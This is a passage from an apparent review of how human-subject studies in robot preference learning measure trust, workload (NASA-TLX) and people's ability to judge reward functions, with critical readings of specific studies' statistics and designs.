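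Ratings of adaptation follow the quality of the options. With information gain, the estimate of the person's weights improves while the options stay as bad as at the start, so the person sees little sign of progress. With the other two methods, people see the options getting better. To rate these items, participants must also judge whether the robot's behaviour changed because of their answers, but they can see only that it changed.

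If the coffee-carrying arm's first routes tip the cup over and its later ones keep it upright, participants would probably say that the robot had become more competent. They would be right, but the arm might still have swapped the weights on the laptop and the person. It could even get good ratings if it ignored participants' answers and showed everyone the same series of improving routes.

The researchers could easily have tested the learned reward as well. The interface already had a button that showed the behaviour the system predicted the person would like best. At the end, the researchers could have shown each participant the predictions from all three methods for the same task, without labels, and asked them to choose. They could also have kept some rankings out of training to test the reward on.

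### Why the teaching experience still matters

The researchers reasonably reply that the process of teaching a robot strongly influences whether people adopt it. An algorithm that would learn perfectly from 50 answers is of little use to someone who gives up after ten because the robot doesn't seem to be learning. Earlier work had mostly judged these systems by the robot's final behaviour, which ignores people who would have given up before then.

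This is a strong reason to measure the experience, but the study did not measure adoption either. Participants taught for a fixed time and received a $10 gift card, so nobody had to decide whether teaching the robot was worth the effort. A better test would let people stop whenever they liked, or leave the robot with them for a month and count how often they taught it something new.

A method can be pleasant to use and also learn an accurate reward. In the simulation with 32 features, the method that showed better options also learned more. Researchers who report both user experience and reward accuracy can tell designers when there is a trade-off.

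### Single items and forced rankings

Some studies use single questions instead of multi-question scales. In *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, 15 participants rated four statements about each system, including "The robot did what I wanted" and "It was easy to train the robot with this system". They also had to choose which robot did the task better and which system they would rather use again.

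A single item takes little time to answer, so researchers can ask it often. In another part of that work, participants rated how easy it was to choose between the two options after every query. They found information-gain queries easier than those from an older method called volume removal (p < 0.005). In two simulated tasks, they also thought the behaviour learned through information gain suited their preferences better (p < 0.05). However, researchers cannot check from a single item whether people understood it as intended.

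A forced ranking is sensitive to small differences because participants cannot give every system the same score, but it doesn't show how small those differences are. In the study with the two robots, participants rated the new method only 0.37 points easier to use than information gain on a nine-point scale, which was not a significant difference, yet they ranked it well ahead overall. They may have had other reasons for preferring it, such as the visible progress, but a ranking does not record them.

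A ranking also doesn't show whether the top choice is good, since a participant who dislikes all three robots still has to put one first. Information gain beat volume removal but came last against the two evolutionary methods, so its rank depended on the alternatives.

### High satisfaction without a comparison

Zhang, Dao and colleagues (2026), in *Vibrotactile Preference Learning*, tested a system that learns which vibrations a person likes in a game controller. Thirteen participants compared 40 pairs of vibrations, which took about 13 minutes, and said how sure they were of each choice. The system then recommended a vibration. Their average satisfaction with it was 6.54 out of 7.

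The study had no comparison condition, such as a rival algorithm, a sham learner or the controller's ordinary vibration, for participants to rate. After the 40 comparisons, participants made three favourite vibrations with sliders, but the researchers used these only to check the model.

The rating shows that people liked the recommended vibration, but not that they liked it because the system had learned their preferences, since a pleasant default might also have scored 6.5. Because the average was so close to the maximum, it would also have been hard to detect a better system with this questionnaire. Participants could have chosen blind between the recommendation, their own favourite and the default in less than a minute, as each vibration lasted three seconds.

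Zhang and colleagues wrote the six-item questionnaire themselves, and some of the items are hard to interpret. Participants rated "I understood what each parameter controls" 6.54, but they controlled the parameters only in the slider task, so their answers may describe the sliders and not the learning system. Participants varied widely in how much they agreed that the confidence rating helped them decide (mean 5.62, standard deviation 1.89).

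The study's validation round is better evidence about the learned reward than its satisfaction score. In that round, the model correctly predicted 48 of 52 choices (92.3%). The test was fairly easy, because each person judged four pairs and the model had predicted a clear preference in all of them. One pair compared the predicted best vibration with the predicted worst, and another was a repeat with the positions swapped.

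The hand-made favourites were a harder test. On average, the model's predicted preferences ranked a person's best one above 81% of possible vibrations. This is well above chance, but it still places almost a fifth of possible vibrations above the one the person had made for themselves.

### Trust, reliance and calibration

Researchers use "trust" for several different things. Reported trust is the attitude people express in a questionnaire. Reliance is behaviour, such as accepting a system's advice or leaving a robot to work unsupervised. Trust is calibrated when it matches how well the system performs. Reliance is appropriate when people accept the system's good decisions and reject its bad ones.

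Suppose the arm proposes ten routes, of which eight are safe. Anna approves all ten. Ben approves seven of the safe routes and rejects the other three. Anna relies on the robot more, but two of her approvals are mistakes that could burn someone. Ben makes one mistake, rejecting a safe route, which wastes a little of his time. Anna would still score higher on a measure of how often people agree with the robot.

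Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies of people who made decisions with advice from an AI system. They distinguish over-reliance, which is accepting wrong advice, from under-reliance, which is rejecting correct advice, and argue that trust scores reveal neither. Someone may trust a system highly because it usually agrees with them, and someone else may distrust it but have no choice about using it. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026) similarly argues that an individual's good judgement depends on whether their trust changes with evidence about the system's performance and whether their actions suit the risk, rather than on how high or low their trust score is.

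Calibration is easier to check when a questionnaire asks for percentages. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* describes a scale that asks people to estimate what percentage of the time a robot will meet certain criteria. If participants expect a robot arm to keep clear of people 90% of the time and it does so on only 60% of test routes, they trust it too much. Even an accurate estimate would not show that they could tell on which routes the arm would come too close.

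### Problems with trust scales

The most widely used questionnaire is the Trust in Automation Scale, which dates from 2000. Five of its 12 items are negative, such as "The system is deceptive", and seven are positive, such as "The system is dependable". People answer from 1 to 7, and researchers usually reverse the negative items and average all 12. This scoring assumes that distrust is the opposite of trust.

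Recent validation studies cast doubt on the assumption that trust and distrust can be measured as a single quality. In *To Trust or Distrust AI*, Scharowski and Brühlmann (2024) had 1,485 people watch and rate interactions with trustworthy and untrustworthy AI systems. The answers fitted two factors, or underlying qualities, rather than one. These were trust and distrust, and the paper argues for measuring them separately.

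McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, also found two factors, even though the 12 items had an alpha of 0.94. A high alpha therefore does not prove that a scale measures only one thing.

Averaging the two factors can hide important differences. A participant might think the arm is dependable at carrying coffee but be very wary of it near people. If they answer 6 to every item, the reversed negative items become 2 and the average is 4.3. Someone with no opinion who answers 4 to every item averages 4, so the two scores are almost the same even though only the first participant has noticed a danger.

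McGrath and colleagues nevertheless consider the scale valid. In their first study, 270 people read about a self-driving car, a shopping assistant or a medical app that had performed well or badly. Trust was 1.6 to 1.9 standard deviations higher when the system had performed well. Trust also predicted whether people intended to use the system.

But the descriptions told these people how well the system had performed, whereas participants who teach a robot often have to work that out from a few trajectories. The study shows that trust scores respond to known performance, but not whether they respond to errors nobody has pointed out. It also measured intentions rather than behaviour.

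The same researchers produced a three-item version because 12 items are too many to ask repeatedly during a task. It gave similar results, but three items are too few to measure trust and distrust separately, so the short version is better for tracking changes than for finding out what worries people.

Many researchers do not use established scales. A review that McGrath and colleagues cite found 30 scales for trust in technology, but studies most often used custom measures, many of them a single question. *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* (2025) adds that many scales lack basic checks, such as an adequate sample, a second sample for validation, and a test of whether the items mean the same thing to different groups.

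The choice of measure can change which system ranks higher. In *Formulating Reinforcement Learning for Human-Robot Collaboration through Off-Policy Evaluation* (Singh, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026), 19 people did four tasks at once with help from an automated agent. Engineers had written the agents' rules and rewards, so this was not preference learning, but the measurement problem is the same. Each person worked with a rule-based agent and with either a trained agent or a version of it that kept learning during the session.

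| Question, answered from 1 to 5 | Rule-based | Trained | Still learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level of trust, asked during the session | 3.04 | 3.54 | 3.20 |
| "I trust the AI", asked afterwards | 3.42 | 3.33 | 3.40 |
| "I can rely on the AI", asked afterwards | 3.42 | 3.66 | 4.00 |

A different agent ranked first on each question. Singh and colleagues conclude from the full questionnaire that people had the most trust in the agent that was still learning, although it also had the highest reported workload. The timing of the questions may explain part of the disagreement. Chance may explain more, because different people used the trained agent and the one that was still learning, with only about ten in each group.

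The published table also omits four of the questionnaire's 19 items, which cover familiarity and the developers' intentions. The remaining groups of items are still usable on their own, but a total from 15 items would not be comparable with a total from 19.

### Robots whose questions reveal what they have learned

People can calibrate their trust only if they have some idea of what the robot has learned. Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey (2021), in *Here's What I've Learned*, point out that people infer this from the robot's questions, often wrongly. Suppose a robot has learned where to stack the dishes but not how high to carry them. The most informative question may compare a low route that stacks the dishes with a high route that drops them somewhere else. A person who sees this question will think the robot is unsure about both the location and the height.

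The method chooses questions by adding two scores: how much the robot is expected to learn from the answer, and how well the options reflect what it has learned so far. In the dishes example, both options would end with the dishes stacked, and only the height would differ.

An online survey first tested whether people infer what a robot is unsure about from the questions it asks. Fifty people watched videos of questions chosen purely to reveal the robot's beliefs, and they correctly identified which of three preferences it was unsure about (p < 0.001).

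Ten people then taught a real robot arm three tasks, once with the new method and once with purely informative questions. They rated the experience on five scales of two items each. Four of the scales had an alpha of at least 0.78. The fifth, on whether the robot improved, had an alpha of 0.25, which for two items means a correlation of about 0.14 between them. For this scale, people rated whether the robot had learned from their answers and improved, and whether it kept asking things it should already have known. A robot could do both, so Habibian and colleagues were right to leave this scale out of their analysis.

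Participants found the new method's questions easier to answer, more revealing and better focused (p < 0.01 for each). The test statistics for the last two are swapped between the paper's text and its table, but both results are significant either way. The p-values are probably too small, since the analysis appears to treat ten people's ratings as about 80 independent ones. Participants' ratings of how well the robot had learned, based on its final behaviour, did not differ significantly (p = 0.233).

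A second study, with ten new participants, compared what people believed with what the robot had learned. In one task, the researchers secretly prevented the robot from learning which cup to pick up. After 12 informative questions, people were unsure whether it had learned any of the three preferences. With the new method, they recognised that it had learned two but not the third (p < 0.001).

In the other task, people could stop teaching and deploy the robot after any question, up to 12. The robot's regret usually fell below the researchers' threshold after two to four questions. People deployed the robot after about six questions with the new method, but nobody deployed it before the limit when it asked informative questions. Calculating regret requires knowing the participants' true preferences. The paper does not explain how the researchers knew these, and one participant changed their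 mind several times.

This is much better evidence about trust than a questionnaire score, because it compares a decision with the robot's actual performance. But it tests calibration in only one direction. The robot in the deployment task could learn everything it needed, so people's main mistake was waiting too long to deploy it. Deploying a robot that has learned the wrong reward is more dangerous. A follow-up could combine the two tasks by giving some people a robot that cannot learn one of their preferences and seeing whether they refuse to deploy it.

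## Measuring workload

Workload is the effort, time pressure and frustration that a task imposes on the person doing it. It affects whether people will put up with teaching a system and may also affect what they teach it. Hart and Staveland (1988) observe in *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)* that people who find a task excessive may drop parts of it, respond quickly or lower their standards. A tired participant comparing routes for the coffee-carrying arm might start watching only the laptop and so give misleading evidence about the person.

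A system that selects queries to reduce its uncertainty may present more closely matched options as it learns, so participants could face the hardest questions when they are most tired.

### The NASA Task Load Index

Hart and Staveland developed the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX) after studying how people rated the workload of laboratory tasks and simulated flights. Kuo, Morris and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic TLX*, cite a review that found it in 522 papers from CHI, a leading conference on human-computer interaction, between 2006 and 2024. Participants rate six things, usually from 0 to 100 in steps of five:

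| Subscale | What the participant rates | From 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | Thinking, deciding, remembering, searching | Low to high |
| Physical demand | Pushing, pulling, turning, controlling | Low to high |
| Temporal demand | Time pressure from the pace of the task | Low to high |
| Performance | How successful they think they were, and how satisfied they are with that | Good to poor |
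| Effort | How hard they had to work, mentally and physically, to perform as they did | Low to high |
| Frustration | Feeling insecure, discouraged, irritated, stressed or annoyed | Low to high |

Suppose someone who has just answered 40 queries about the coffee-carrying arm gives ratings of 70, 10, 40, 30, 60 and 30, in the order of the table. The unweighted score, often called Raw TLX, is the average:

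$$\frac{70 + 10 + 40 + 30 + 60 + 30}{6} = 40$$

The original method also asks which factors contributed most to the workload. The participant sees every possible pair of the six factors, 15 pairs in all, and picks the more important one each time. A factor's weight is the number of times the participant picked it, from 0 to 5. If the weights are 5, 0, 2, 3, 4 and 1, the weighted score is

$$\frac{5(70) + 0(10) + 2(40) + 3(30) + 4(60) + 1(30)}{15} = \frac{790}{15} \approx 53$$

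The weighted score is higher because this person gave the most weight to mental demand and effort, which they also rated highest.

Weighting the ratings can change which task scores higher. Suppose the same person then teaches the arm by pushing it along a route, and only two ratings change: mental demand falls to 50 and physical demand rises to 60. The unweighted score rises from 40 to 45, but with the same weights the weighted score falls from 53 to 46. Hart and Staveland recommend collecting weights for each type of task. That would help here, because someone who has just pushed a robot arm would probably give physical demand some weight.

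Hart and Staveland introduced the weights because people define workload differently, which makes their ratings vary. But *Weight watchers*, a critique of the weighting method, points out that consistent answers always give the most important factor a weight of 0.33 and do not allow ties. The least important factor gets no weight, even if the person thinks all six matter about equally.

Hart (2006), in *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later*, reports that 29 studies had compared weighted and unweighted scoring. Some found the unweighted score more sensitive, some less and some equally so, and she concludes that researchers can use either. Unweighted scores are usually adequate when each participant tries every condition, since differences between people largely cancel out. Researchers should still choose the method before they see the results.

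### The participant's estimate of success

The performance rating is the participant's own opinion of how well they did. A participant who has seen the arm take only routes A and C may think they taught it perfectly, even if it learned the swapped weights. If that belief changes their performance rating from 30 to 0, the unweighted score falls by 5 points and the weighted score by 6. A system can therefore get a lower workload score by making people feel more successful, even if the teaching takes just as much work.

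In Hart and Staveland's validation study, in which six men did 13 tasks, the performance subscale had the weakest correlation with a separate rating of overall workload. Its correlation was 0.46, compared with 0.67 to 0.84 for the other five subscales. Researchers concerned about this subscale can report the six ratings separately and check whether a difference in the overall score depends on the performance rating.

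The item also runs in an unexpected direction, with good performance at the low end. If the person in the example misread it and answered 70 instead of 30, their unweighted score would be 47.

### Why published scores are often not comparable

Researchers often change the scale, drop items or combine the ratings differently while keeping the questionnaire's name. The same answers from the example could produce any of these scores:

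| Scoring | Result |
|---|---|
| Average of six ratings, from 0 to 100 | 40 |
| Weighted average | 53 |
| Sum of six ratings | 240 |
| Average without physical demand | 46 |
| Average on an equivalent scale from 1 to 7 | 3.4 |

This is common in recent studies. *Just Like This* (2026) averages six ratings from 0 to 100. *RecalibrateGPT* (2026), a study of chatbot interfaces, averages six ratings from 1 to 7, and *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) uses the same range but leaves out physical demand. *Assist-As-Needed* (2025), a study of a robot that helps people with dementia take medication, collects ratings from 1 to 10 and rescales them to 0 to 100.

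To convert ratings from a 1-to-7 scale to a 0-to-100 scale, researchers subtract the lowest possible answer, divide by the range and multiply by 100. *RecalibrateGPT* reports average workloads of 2.7 and 5.4 for two interfaces, which become 28 and 73. Dividing by 7 without first subtracting 1 would give 39 and 77. Even the correct conversion doesn't make the scores fully comparable, because people may use a scale with seven options differently from one with 21. *Design Matters* (2025) finds that scale design and the rounding of answers both affect NASA-TLX results.

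In *Should we use the NASA-TLX in HCI?* (2025), Babaei, Dingler and colleagues examined a random sample of 75 CHI papers that measured workload, mostly from the decade to 2020. Fourteen changed the number of points on the scale, five added items, and six compared workload using only some of the subscales. Only 16 stated whether they used the weighted or unweighted version. Two treated the mental demand item alone as a measure of mental workload.

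Hart accepts that adapting the questionnaire to a task can be an excellent strategy, but says researchers should validate the new version before using it. She also objects to calling it NASA-TLX when it has little in common with the original. Workload scores of 40 in one preference-learning study and 55 in another are therefore little help in judging which system is easier to teach. Comparisons are much safer between conditions in the same study, where everyone answered the same questions.

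### Objections and replies

Babaei and colleagues question whether researchers in human-computer interaction should use NASA-TLX by default. They point out that mental workload has no agreed definition, and cite a review that found 68. They also argue that a single total score treats attention as one pool of resources, when people may have separate resources for seeing, hearing and other activities. For example, it is easier to listen to directions while driving than to read them. A total score also gives designers little help, because knowing that participants were frustrated does not show what to change.

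In *The Mathematical Meaninglessness of the NASA Task Load Index*, Bolton, Biltekoff and Humphrey (2023) argue that neither usual way of calculating the index's total score is mathematically meaningful, partly because effort ratings are not directly comparable with ratings on the other five scales.

The HRI Scale Database rates NASA-TLX at 38% on its checklist for developing questionnaires, which would be five of the 13 criteria. The rating mostly reflects how the questionnaire was developed and documented, so it is weaker evidence than a direct test of whether scores respond to workload.

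Babaei and colleagues had 98 people type sentences using only the space bar. Groups of letters lit up in turn, for one second each in the easy version and half a second in the hard one, and participants pressed the bar when the right group was lit. People in the hard version needed about twice as many steps per character (11.8 against 5.6), but their average workload was not significantly different (48 against 52). The correlation between workload and typing speed was only −0.23.

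These results are less damaging than they look, because the steps in the hard version were twice as fast. The averages therefore imply about 5.9 seconds per character in the hard version, compared with 5.6 in the easy version. People may have missed more letters in the hard version but waited less time for each one to come round again, and the two versions may have been about equally demanding.

Each participant also tried only one version, so none could compare the versions. Hart and Staveland had warned that people rate workload relative to similar experiences, and recommended showing participants examples of the range of difficulty. Babaei and colleagues acknowledge that the lack of a reference task could explain the result, and that one experiment cannot invalidate a questionnaire. But their study is a good reason for caution when comparing workload ratings from separate groups that teach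 different systems.

Critics also object that the six ratings are often correlated, but Hart takes this as a sign that they measure aspects of the same thing. She also expects workload and performance to diverge, because people can do well on a difficult task by working harder, so she thinks designers need to measure both.

De Winter (2014), in *Controversy in human factors constructs and the explosive use of the NASA-TLX*, places concepts such as workload towards the "operational" end of measurement, where the procedure largely defines what the score means and the score does not have to correspond to a quantity in the person's head. This is a reasonable answer to the objection that nobody can define workload, but it makes it more important that the score has practical use. In preference learning, a useful workload score should predict something researchers care about, such as when people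 will stop teaching or start making mistakes.

In *Investigating the Task Load of Investigating the Task Load in Visualization Studies*, Pahr and Di Bartolomeo (2025) defend the full weighted version of NASA-TLX because it shows what made a task demanding for each person. They used NASA-TLX to measure the workload of completing NASA-TLX. Seven people who had used the full version on a chart-reading task averaged 65 with weights and 52 without. The weights raised the average, but this doesn't show that 65 is the better estimate. The full version took a median of 156 seconds, compared with 81 for the unweighted one, and people found it more frustrating. With only 20 completed responses across three versions, these differences are very uncertain.

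Pahr and Di Bartolomeo also warn that analysing the six subscale ratings separately requires a correction for multiple tests. A study that reports only the one subscale that differed deserves some suspicion.

### Other measures

| Measure | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Paas scale | One rating of mental effort, from 1 to 9 | Does not show what caused the effort |
| Secondary task | Participants respond to a signal while teaching, and slower reactions suggest a heavier load | The extra task adds to the workload |
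| Response time | The time taken to answer each query | A slow answer may reflect care or a long video |
| Physiological signals | Sensors record heart activity, eye movements, pupil size or brain activity | Needs equipment, and researchers disagree about which signals are most reliable |

The Paas scale takes only a few seconds, so researchers can use it repeatedly during a session. A participant who finds the first 30 queries easy and the last ten exhausting may give a middling NASA-TLX score at the end. A Paas rating after every ten queries would show when mental effort rose, and researchers could then shorten the session or add a break.

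Physiological signals can track workload without interrupting the participant, but they may not measure the same thing as a questionnaire. Matthews (2019) suggests that workload ratings may reflect how people perceive themselves and be only loosely related to what happens in the brain. If a participant reports a light load but their pupils indicate a heavy one, researchers have no agreed way to decide which is right. The report may better predict whether the participant will come back, and the pupils might better predict whether they are about to make mistakes, but both possibilities need testing.

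Kuo and colleagues have AI agents simulate a task and forecast the NASA-TLX scores people would give. The forecasts were closest to people's scores when the agents had a human persona and carried out the task, but agents and people were sensitive to different sources of workload. Researchers could use such forecasts to find a badly designed teaching interface before recruiting anyone, though Kuo and colleagues do not propose them as a replacement for user studies.

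### Comparing four types of feedback

In *Interaction Considerations in Learning from Humans*, Koppol, Admoni and Simmons (2021) compared the workload of four ways to teach a system. They recruited 150 people online and analysed data from 144. Half worked on Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft upright between two flags, and the other half worked on image captions.

| Type of feedback | In Lunar Lander | In image captioning |
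|---|---|---|
| Showing | Fly the lander | Type a one-word caption |
| Categorising | Give a landing attempt a thumbs-up or thumbs-down | Give a caption a thumbs-up or thumbs-down |
| Sorting | Choose the better of two attempts | Choose the better of two captions |
| Evaluating | Mark the best part of an attempt with a slider | Mark the parts of the image that best justify a caption |

Sorting is the usual preference query. Each participant answered five questions of each query type, in counterbalanced order. While answering, they also had to press a key whenever a circle on the screen turned pink. After each type, they rated their mental effort on the Paas scale and answered single items from NASA-TLX and the System Usability Scale.

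These were the significant differences:

| Measure | Lunar Lander | Image captioning |
|---|---|---|
| Mental effort | Evaluating was highest, and sorting was higher than categorising | Evaluating was highest |
| Response time | Evaluating was slowest, and sorting was slower than showing or categorising | Evaluating was slowest |
| Reaction to the pink circle | Showing was slower than categorising | Evaluating was fastest |
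| Confidence in each answer | Showing and categorising were higher than sorting and evaluating | Showing was highest, followed by categorising |
| Frustration, complexity and difficulty of use | Evaluating was worst on all three | Evaluating was worst on all three |

(For mental effort, the paper prints test statistics close to zero beside p-values below 0.001. Both cannot be right, and the printed statistics are probably p-values.)

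Participants liked evaluating least in both tasks. They liked showing most in Lunar Lander and categorising most in image captioning, with sorting second in both. Koppol and colleagues had expected types of feedback with more possible responses to be harder to use. Showing was an exception, perhaps because people flying a lander or naming an object do not consider every possible action or word.

In image captioning, the Paas scale and the secondary task gave opposite rankings for evaluating. Participants rated it as the most demanding type of feedback on the Paas scale, yet they reacted fastest to the secondary task's circle while doing it, which would normally indicate the lightest load.

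Koppol and colleagues suggest that because people spent longer on the demanding questions, they had more opportunities to respond to the circle, which may have influenced their reaction times. But evaluating also took the longest in Lunar Lander, and reactions there were not significantly faster. Extra time alone therefore does not seem to explain the faster reactions, though it could still contribute, since the differences in response time were statistically much clearer in image captioning.

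Whether people can look away from the main task may also matter. Someone working on a still image can pause to check the circle, but a lander keeps falling during the check. This would fit the slower reactions of people flying the lander compared with those giving a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. If this explanation is right, the secondary task measures how much attention people can spare at a given moment, while the Paas scale measures how much effort the whole job took. Marking parts of an image could take a lot of effort and still allow plenty of pauses.

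Researchers could test these explanations by analysing only the first few seconds of each question, so that every type of feedback had the same amount of time. If people still reacted fastest when evaluating in the image captioning task, extra time could not be the cause. Researchers could also let people pause the lander videos and see whether they reacted faster.

### Ratings and preferences

*Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning* (White, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compared preference queries with a method in which people rate one clip at a time as good or bad. Twenty people used both methods for 30 minutes each, in random order, to teach a simulated robot to run, swim or do a backflip. After each session, they answered four questions modelled on NASA-TLX about difficulty, success, effort and frustration.

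Participants tended to find giving preferences more demanding and frustrating than giving ratings, and thought they did the task better with ratings. Yet they liked the two methods equally, and one participant favored preferences because they were more challenging. White and colleagues report no significance tests for the questionnaire, so its results are only suggestive.

People took about 4.3 seconds to give a rating and 6.9 to give a preference. Some of that gap is the time needed to watch another clip, which lasted one or two seconds. The rest may reflect harder decisions, especially in the running task, where the two clips were often very similar and a preference took more than twice as long as a rating.

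Robots trained on ratings performed about as well as those trained on preferences, or better. This is good evidence that rating, the easier method, can be the better use of half an hour. But participants gave about 420 ratings in that time and only 260 preferences, so the study cannot show whether the easier work made each answer more accurate.

### When low workload is a bad sign

A participant who answers preference queries without watching the clips will finish quickly and could truthfully report almost no mental demand. If a new interface halves both workload and response time, researchers therefore need to check that people are still paying attention. They can repeat some queries with the options swapped, include a few with an obvious answer, and look for people who respond before the clips could have finished.

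The system may also be asking questions that are too easy to be useful. Choosing between routes A and C takes less thought than choosing between A and B, but only the second choice can expose the swapped weights. A system that asked only about A and C would get a lower workload score and learn less.

Babaei and colleagues describe a common view that performance is best at a moderate workload and worse when people have too much or too little to do. But Hart notes that people can report extremely high workload after an apparently undemanding task that requires them to stay alert for rare events. A long session of nearly identical clips could have the same effect, and simplifying each query might not help.

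### Direct evidence about answer quality

The evidence that workload makes people's answers worse is mostly indirect. Koppol and colleagues cite research from other fields linking cognitive load to distraction and poor performance, but they did not report how accurate their own participants' answers were. They might have been able to, because they made the lander clips themselves and half of the clips showed successful landings. Their participants answered only five questions of each type, too few to show what happens after an hour of answering.

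Results from preference-learning studies are hard to interpret for other reasons. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspected that tiredness explained why their regret training failed to carry over to a new task, but they did not vary tiredness separately. In the coffee-carrying study, the learned reward became much more accurate without a detectable change in workload. This shows that better questions can improve a reward without making people's work easier, but it does not show whether easier work would also improve the reward.

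Even a strong correlation between workload and errors would not show which one causes the other. Babaei and colleagues point out that poor performance can make a task feel more demanding. Someone who realises they have been giving the robot bad answers may become frustrated and so rate the workload higher.

An experiment could test whether workload affects the accuracy of people's answers by changing the workload directly. Participants would teach an assigned reward, so that every query had a correct answer, and would answer half the queries while remembering a string of digits. They would also rate their mental effort after every ten queries. If accuracy fell when they had digits to remember, the extra load would be the likely cause, and the ratings would show whether participants noticed it.

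With 40 queries in each condition, such a study would need only 25 people to have about an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 85% to 80%, provided the effect was similar for everyone. To find out whether workload scores predict mistakes, researchers could then check whether the people whose ratings rose most also became less accurate.

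## Testing whether people can judge and use a reward function

To test whether people can recognise or fix a bad reward function, researchers give them tasks with checkable results, such as choosing the better of two reward functions or deciding whether an agent has got worse. Questionnaires don't measure these abilities, only what people think of a system.

### How people get rewards wrong

Hungry-Thirsty is a small game that researchers use to study reward design. An agent moves around a four-by-four grid with food in one corner and water in another. It is hungry unless it ate on the previous step, and it cannot eat while thirsty. On each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The aim is to spend as many of the 200 steps as possible without hunger, and the best policy achieves about 96.

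A designer has to choose four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. These two reward functions come from a study by Muslimani and colleagues, who trained agents on both:

| | First reward | Second reward |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | −5 | −5 |
| Hungry but not thirsty | 0 | 1.5 |
| Thirsty but not hungry | 3.25 | 3.25 |
| Neither | 5 | 5 |
| Average steps without hunger after training | 31.6 | 1.2 |

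Both functions put the four states in a sensible order, and they differ in only one number. But the second gives the agent a reward of 1.5 for every step on which it is hungry and not thirsty, so the agent can keep collecting reward by standing next to the water and drinking, and agents trained on this function almost never ate.

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) watched experts design rewards. The experts typically made the mistake of judging how good each state was on its own, although an agent maximises total reward over time. They also tended to tune a reward until it worked with one learning algorithm, which could make it a poor fit for another.

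Designers may do better if they can work on one situation at a time. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018) let people write a separate reward for each environment, then inferred a common reward from all of them. In user studies with a grid world and a robot arm, this was faster and easier than writing a single reward for all the environments together, and it produced better rewards. The method helped most when the problem divided into simpler parts.

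### Choosing between two rewards

Muslimani and colleagues used Hungry-Thirsty to test whether people choose reward functions better with TAC, which scores how closely a reward function's ranking of trajectories matches a person's. Many of the candidate functions came from the 31 that Booth and colleagues had collected from people. Eleven reinforcement-learning practitioners studied an expert's ranking of 12 trajectories, with videos, and then chose between pairs of reward functions. Each person made these choices under three conditions: with the two functions alone, with a TAC score for each function, and with the scores plus a plot of where each function's ranking differed from the expert's.

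| | Rewards alone | With TAC | With TAC and plot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the reward that trained better agents | 65% | 93% | 95% |
| Workload, from 1 to 7 | 3.19 | 1.96 | 1.83 |
| Average time, in minutes | 11.0 | 5.6 | 6.6 |

The differences in success and workload were significant, but those in time were not after correction for multiple tests. The times also exclude the work of producing the expert's ranking. Without TAC, 55% of participants did no better than guessing, although three of the 11 got every answer right.

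The researchers ranked the trajectories by the number of steps without hunger instead of asking a human expert, and they used the same measure to decide which reward was better. TAC therefore measured agreement with the quantity that determined the right answer, so a participant could do well by picking the higher score without understanding either function. With a real expert, who makes mistakes and may care about several things, the higher score would sometimes belong to the worse reward. Muslimani and colleagues acknowledge that the score could mislead designers if the expert's stated preferences do not reflect what the expert believes.

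The questions were also very similar. In all 12 pairs, the better function was the one that gave less reward for being hungry but not thirsty, and in eight of them the wrong answer was one of the same two functions. Anyone who spotted the pattern could have answered every question correctly, which may be how three people got them all right without help. The study is good evidence that practitioners can use TAC to avoid this particular error, but it provides little evidence about other errors.

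Ten of the 11 participants said that one of the conditions with TAC best improved their understanding of the reward functions. The researchers did not test this understanding, but they could have hidden the scores and asked people to predict what an agent trained on each function would do.

### Tuning a reward by hand

In a second study, Muslimani and colleagues had practitioners set the reward weights themselves for Lunar Lander, which has eight reward features, including distance from the landing pad, tilt, fuel use and crashing. One of the researchers acted as the expert and chose the better clip in 148 pairs, this time watching the videos without seeing any numbers. Participants saw 15 of these pairs and adjusted the weights until they were satisfied.

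After every adjustment, all participants saw the total reward that their weights gave to each clip. Six also saw the TAC score. The control group of five could have worked out roughly the same score by counting how often their weights agreed with the expert, so the study tested the value of having a summary.

The researchers then trained agents on each person's final reward and recorded how often they landed on the pad. The average was 63% for the group with TAC and 20% for the control group. The individual results look rather different:

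| Group | TAC of final reward | Landed on the pad | Adjustments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.68 | 0% | 8 |
| Control | 0.61 | 0% | 21 |
| Control | 0.24 | 0% | 79 |
| Control | 0.41 | 0% | 54 |
| Control | 0.64 | 99% | 86 |
| With TAC | 0.75 | 60% | 19 |
| With TAC | 0.62 | 100% | 5 |
| With TAC | 0.42 | 0% | 16 |
| With TAC | 0.73 | 17% | 55 |
| With TAC | 0.76 | 100% | 80 |
| With TAC | 0.81 | 99% | 89 |

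The control group's 20% comes entirely from one person. The published p-value of 0.042 is from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.08. If one more person in the control group had succeeded, the one-sided value would have risen to about 0.12. The researchers ran 125 landings for each reward, but the comparison includes only 11 people.

The weights may be more informative than the averages. One participant gave a positive weight to crashing, and two others rewarded the lander for moving away from the pad. All 11 participants had a master's degree or a doctorate and used reinforcement learning in their work, so expertise does not prevent basic sign errors. The three rewards with these errors had the lowest TAC scores and never produced a landing on the pad. One of the three participants could see the score and stopped at 0.42 after 16 adjustments. A score can show people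 that something is wrong, but they still have to find the mistake and decide what score is high enough.

A fairly high TAC did not guarantee successful landings either. One participant assigned a reward of 1,000 for a safe landing and nothing for anything else. This reward function had a TAC of 0.73, but agents trained with it landed on the pad only 17% of the time. It gives an agent no guidance until the agent happens to land safely, and it does not distinguish the pad from the ground beside it. Across all 11 participants, the correlation between TAC and landing success was about 0.6.

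Participants with TAC reported a lower workload than those without it (2.8 against 4.1, p = 0.018). They said that they had put in less effort, felt less frustrated and been more successful. Their reported success is hard to interpret, because no participant saw an agent trained on their own weights, and only the TAC group had a score for judging their progress. The average number of adjustments was similar, at 44 with TAC and 50 without, but individuals varied widely in both groups, from 5 to 89 with TAC and from 8 to 86 without.

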